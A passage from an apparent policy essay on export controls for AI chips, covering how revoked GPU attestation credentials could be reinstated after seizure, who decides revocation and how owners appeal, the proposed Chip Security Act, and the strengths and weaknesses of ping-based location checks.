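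The harm from a mistaken revocation depends on the method used. A wrongly published token can expose an owner's past reports, and a later correction can't undo that exposure. An issuer that only suspects a diversion would therefore do better to refuse renewal or use an issuer-based entry.

### Returning seized chips to use

A smuggled chip can return to lawful use. US authorities seized more than $50 million in NVIDIA hardware and cash in the investigation that included Hao Global, according to The Cipher Brief. If a government sells or reuses seized GPUs, their new owners may need valid attestation reports.

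Reversing the revocation is simplest with expiring credentials, because the issuer only has to resume renewing them. With an issuer-based list, the issuer removes the entry. With identifying certificates, the issuer can lift a temporary hold, or issue a new certificate if the revocation was permanent. If the issuer published a token that doesn't expire, it has to enrol the chip again with a new credential and token, since anyone who saved the old token could still recognise signatures made with the old credential.

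However, a smuggler may have extracted the key while he had the chip. If the issuer restores the old credential, any copy of the key will work again too. A seized chip should therefore get a new attestation key and credential, and the old ones should stay revoked. This isn't enough if the smuggler also obtained the secret from which the chip derives its new keys. A cautious issuer might refuse to reinstate any chip that shows signs of tampering, and the government could still use that chip for work that needs no attestation.

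### Who decides, and how an owner can appeal

At present, the maker of a chip decides whether to revoke the chip's certificate. The maker has the necessary records, but it also has commercial reasons to keep a large customer or punish a disloyal one. A government agency has more authority to judge an export violation, though it could use revocation to pressure a foreign country.

One solution would be to split the decision between the maker and an export authority, so that the maker could act quickly without making an early mistake permanent. The maker could place a temporary hold on a chip after receiving credible evidence that it was diverted, and the hold would lapse unless the authority confirmed it within, say, 30 days. The maker would notify the last recorded owner, and an independent body would hear appeals.

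Giving notice of a revocation can conflict with an investigation. In the Super Micro case, about ten months passed between the alleged shipments in spring 2025 and the unsealing of the indictment. If investigators had asked NVIDIA to revoke the GPUs during that time, any buyer who checked their status could have warned the smugglers. Prosecutors may therefore prefer to leave diverted chips valid until they make arrests. Brickell and Li wanted revocation managers to publish the evidence behind each revocation when verifiers didn't trust the managers, but prosecutors may be unable to publish it for the same reason.

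An owner can appeal by showing purchase records and letting an inspector see the machine. In an anonymous scheme, the owner also has to prove that this chip is the one on the list. With EPID's issuer-based list, for example, the chip can recompute its enrolment value and sign a fresh random number from the inspector. The chip is then no longer anonymous to the inspector, but other verifiers learn nothing new.

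### The Chip Security Act

A chip can be revoked by serial number only after somebody learns that it is missing. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make that discovery more likely. Eastland wrote in early December 2026 that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* adds that chipmakers would have to report credible information about diversion and that the department would study further safeguards.

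Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in the Senate in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, exporters could meet the Senate version's requirements with export certificates, periodic check-ins with a server, or authentication software. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act on March 26, 2026.

The Senate then included the act in its version of the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to keep it in the final bill, and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last necessary approval, according to Eastland's sources. The act was not yet law because Congress had not passed the final bill,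 though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The act provides for locating chips and reporting diversion, but not for disabling chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, quotes an earlier version as not requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The provisions that Eastland and Asianet Newsable describe don't mention revoking attestation credentials either. A maker that discovered a diversion would have to report it but could choose whether to revoke the chip.

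Anonymous attestation would complicate the location checks. If a GPU proved only that it belonged to a group, one GPU in Singapore could answer the checks in place of thousands that had left the country. Each GPU would need to identify itself to whoever checks its location, but it could use a separate key for this and remain anonymous to its customers.

### Whether location checks would work

Supporters argue that location checks would catch diversion that paperwork misses. In a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen found that the two best methods were physical inspections and "ping-based" checks, which estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a signal. They found ping-based checks more cost-effective and concluded that the best system would probably combine them with a small number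 of inspections.

The Super Micro case illustrates why it makes sense to combine ping-based checks with physical inspections. Dummy servers may fool an inspector who only reads labels, but they can't answer a ping. However, IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that ping-based checks reveal little while chips are in transit or storage. A server that is switched off in a warehouse or on a ship to China can't answer, so someone has to visit the warehouse and switch it on. IAPS also warns that smugglers can stage video inspections.

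According to Eastland, a semiconductor industry group that includes NVIDIA has objected to compulsory tracking, calling it untested and possibly infeasible. That objection is weaker now that NVIDIA plans to make some overseas cloud companies use Fleet Intelligence.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that owners could send pings through proxies, that tracking systems would give hackers a new target, and that lawful companies would bear most of the cost and have to deal with false alarms.

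A proxy can't make a distant chip seem close, so the argument about proxies is only partly right. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* makes the same point and says that companies should report a chip when the area where it could be becomes suspiciously large. A smuggler could defeat the location check by extracting the chip's key and using a copy of it near the approved site, which is why Tee and Happel want to replace keys with fingerprints. The objections about costs and false alarms are harder to dismiss, especially if a maker automatically revokes chips that fail a check.

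Hoefer also notes that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. ChinaTalk estimates that rented computing abroad supplies two-fifths of China's AI computing power. Location checks would show these GPUs where their licences allow them to be, so to revoke them an overseer would need evidence about who was renting them.

NVIDIA disputes that smuggling is a serious problem. It told Tom's Hardware that the diversion found in recent court cases came to "less than one half of one percent", The Vanguard USA reports. The research group Epoch AI estimated that smuggled GPUs provide about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it, according to Tom's Hardware. The figures aren't directly comparable, since court cases include only smugglers who were caught. If Epoch AI is right, revocation lists could grow far beyond 10,000 entries.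 A list of certificates could easily handle that many, but EPID's proofs could not.

Chinese critics worry about surveillance and backdoors. Garattoni's *EUA incluem rastreador espião em servidores de IA, diz agência* relays a Reuters report that US authorities had hidden trackers in some AI servers and their packaging. The state news agency Xinhua accused the United States of running a "surveillance empire", and Chinese authorities reportedly discouraged companies from using NVIDIA's H20.

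The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the act would not create a backdoor like the one in the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that let law enforcement read private messages. It says companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This answers the fear that the checks would expose the data on a chip, but not the concern about location, because a foreign company would still know where the machines were and might have to tell its government.

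A lawful buyer in China also has reason to worry that the US government could order a US maker to revoke the buyer's chips during a political dispute. Chinese verifiers could guard against this by using their own software and ignoring the maker's revocation list. But verifiers that serve a smuggler's customers could do the same.
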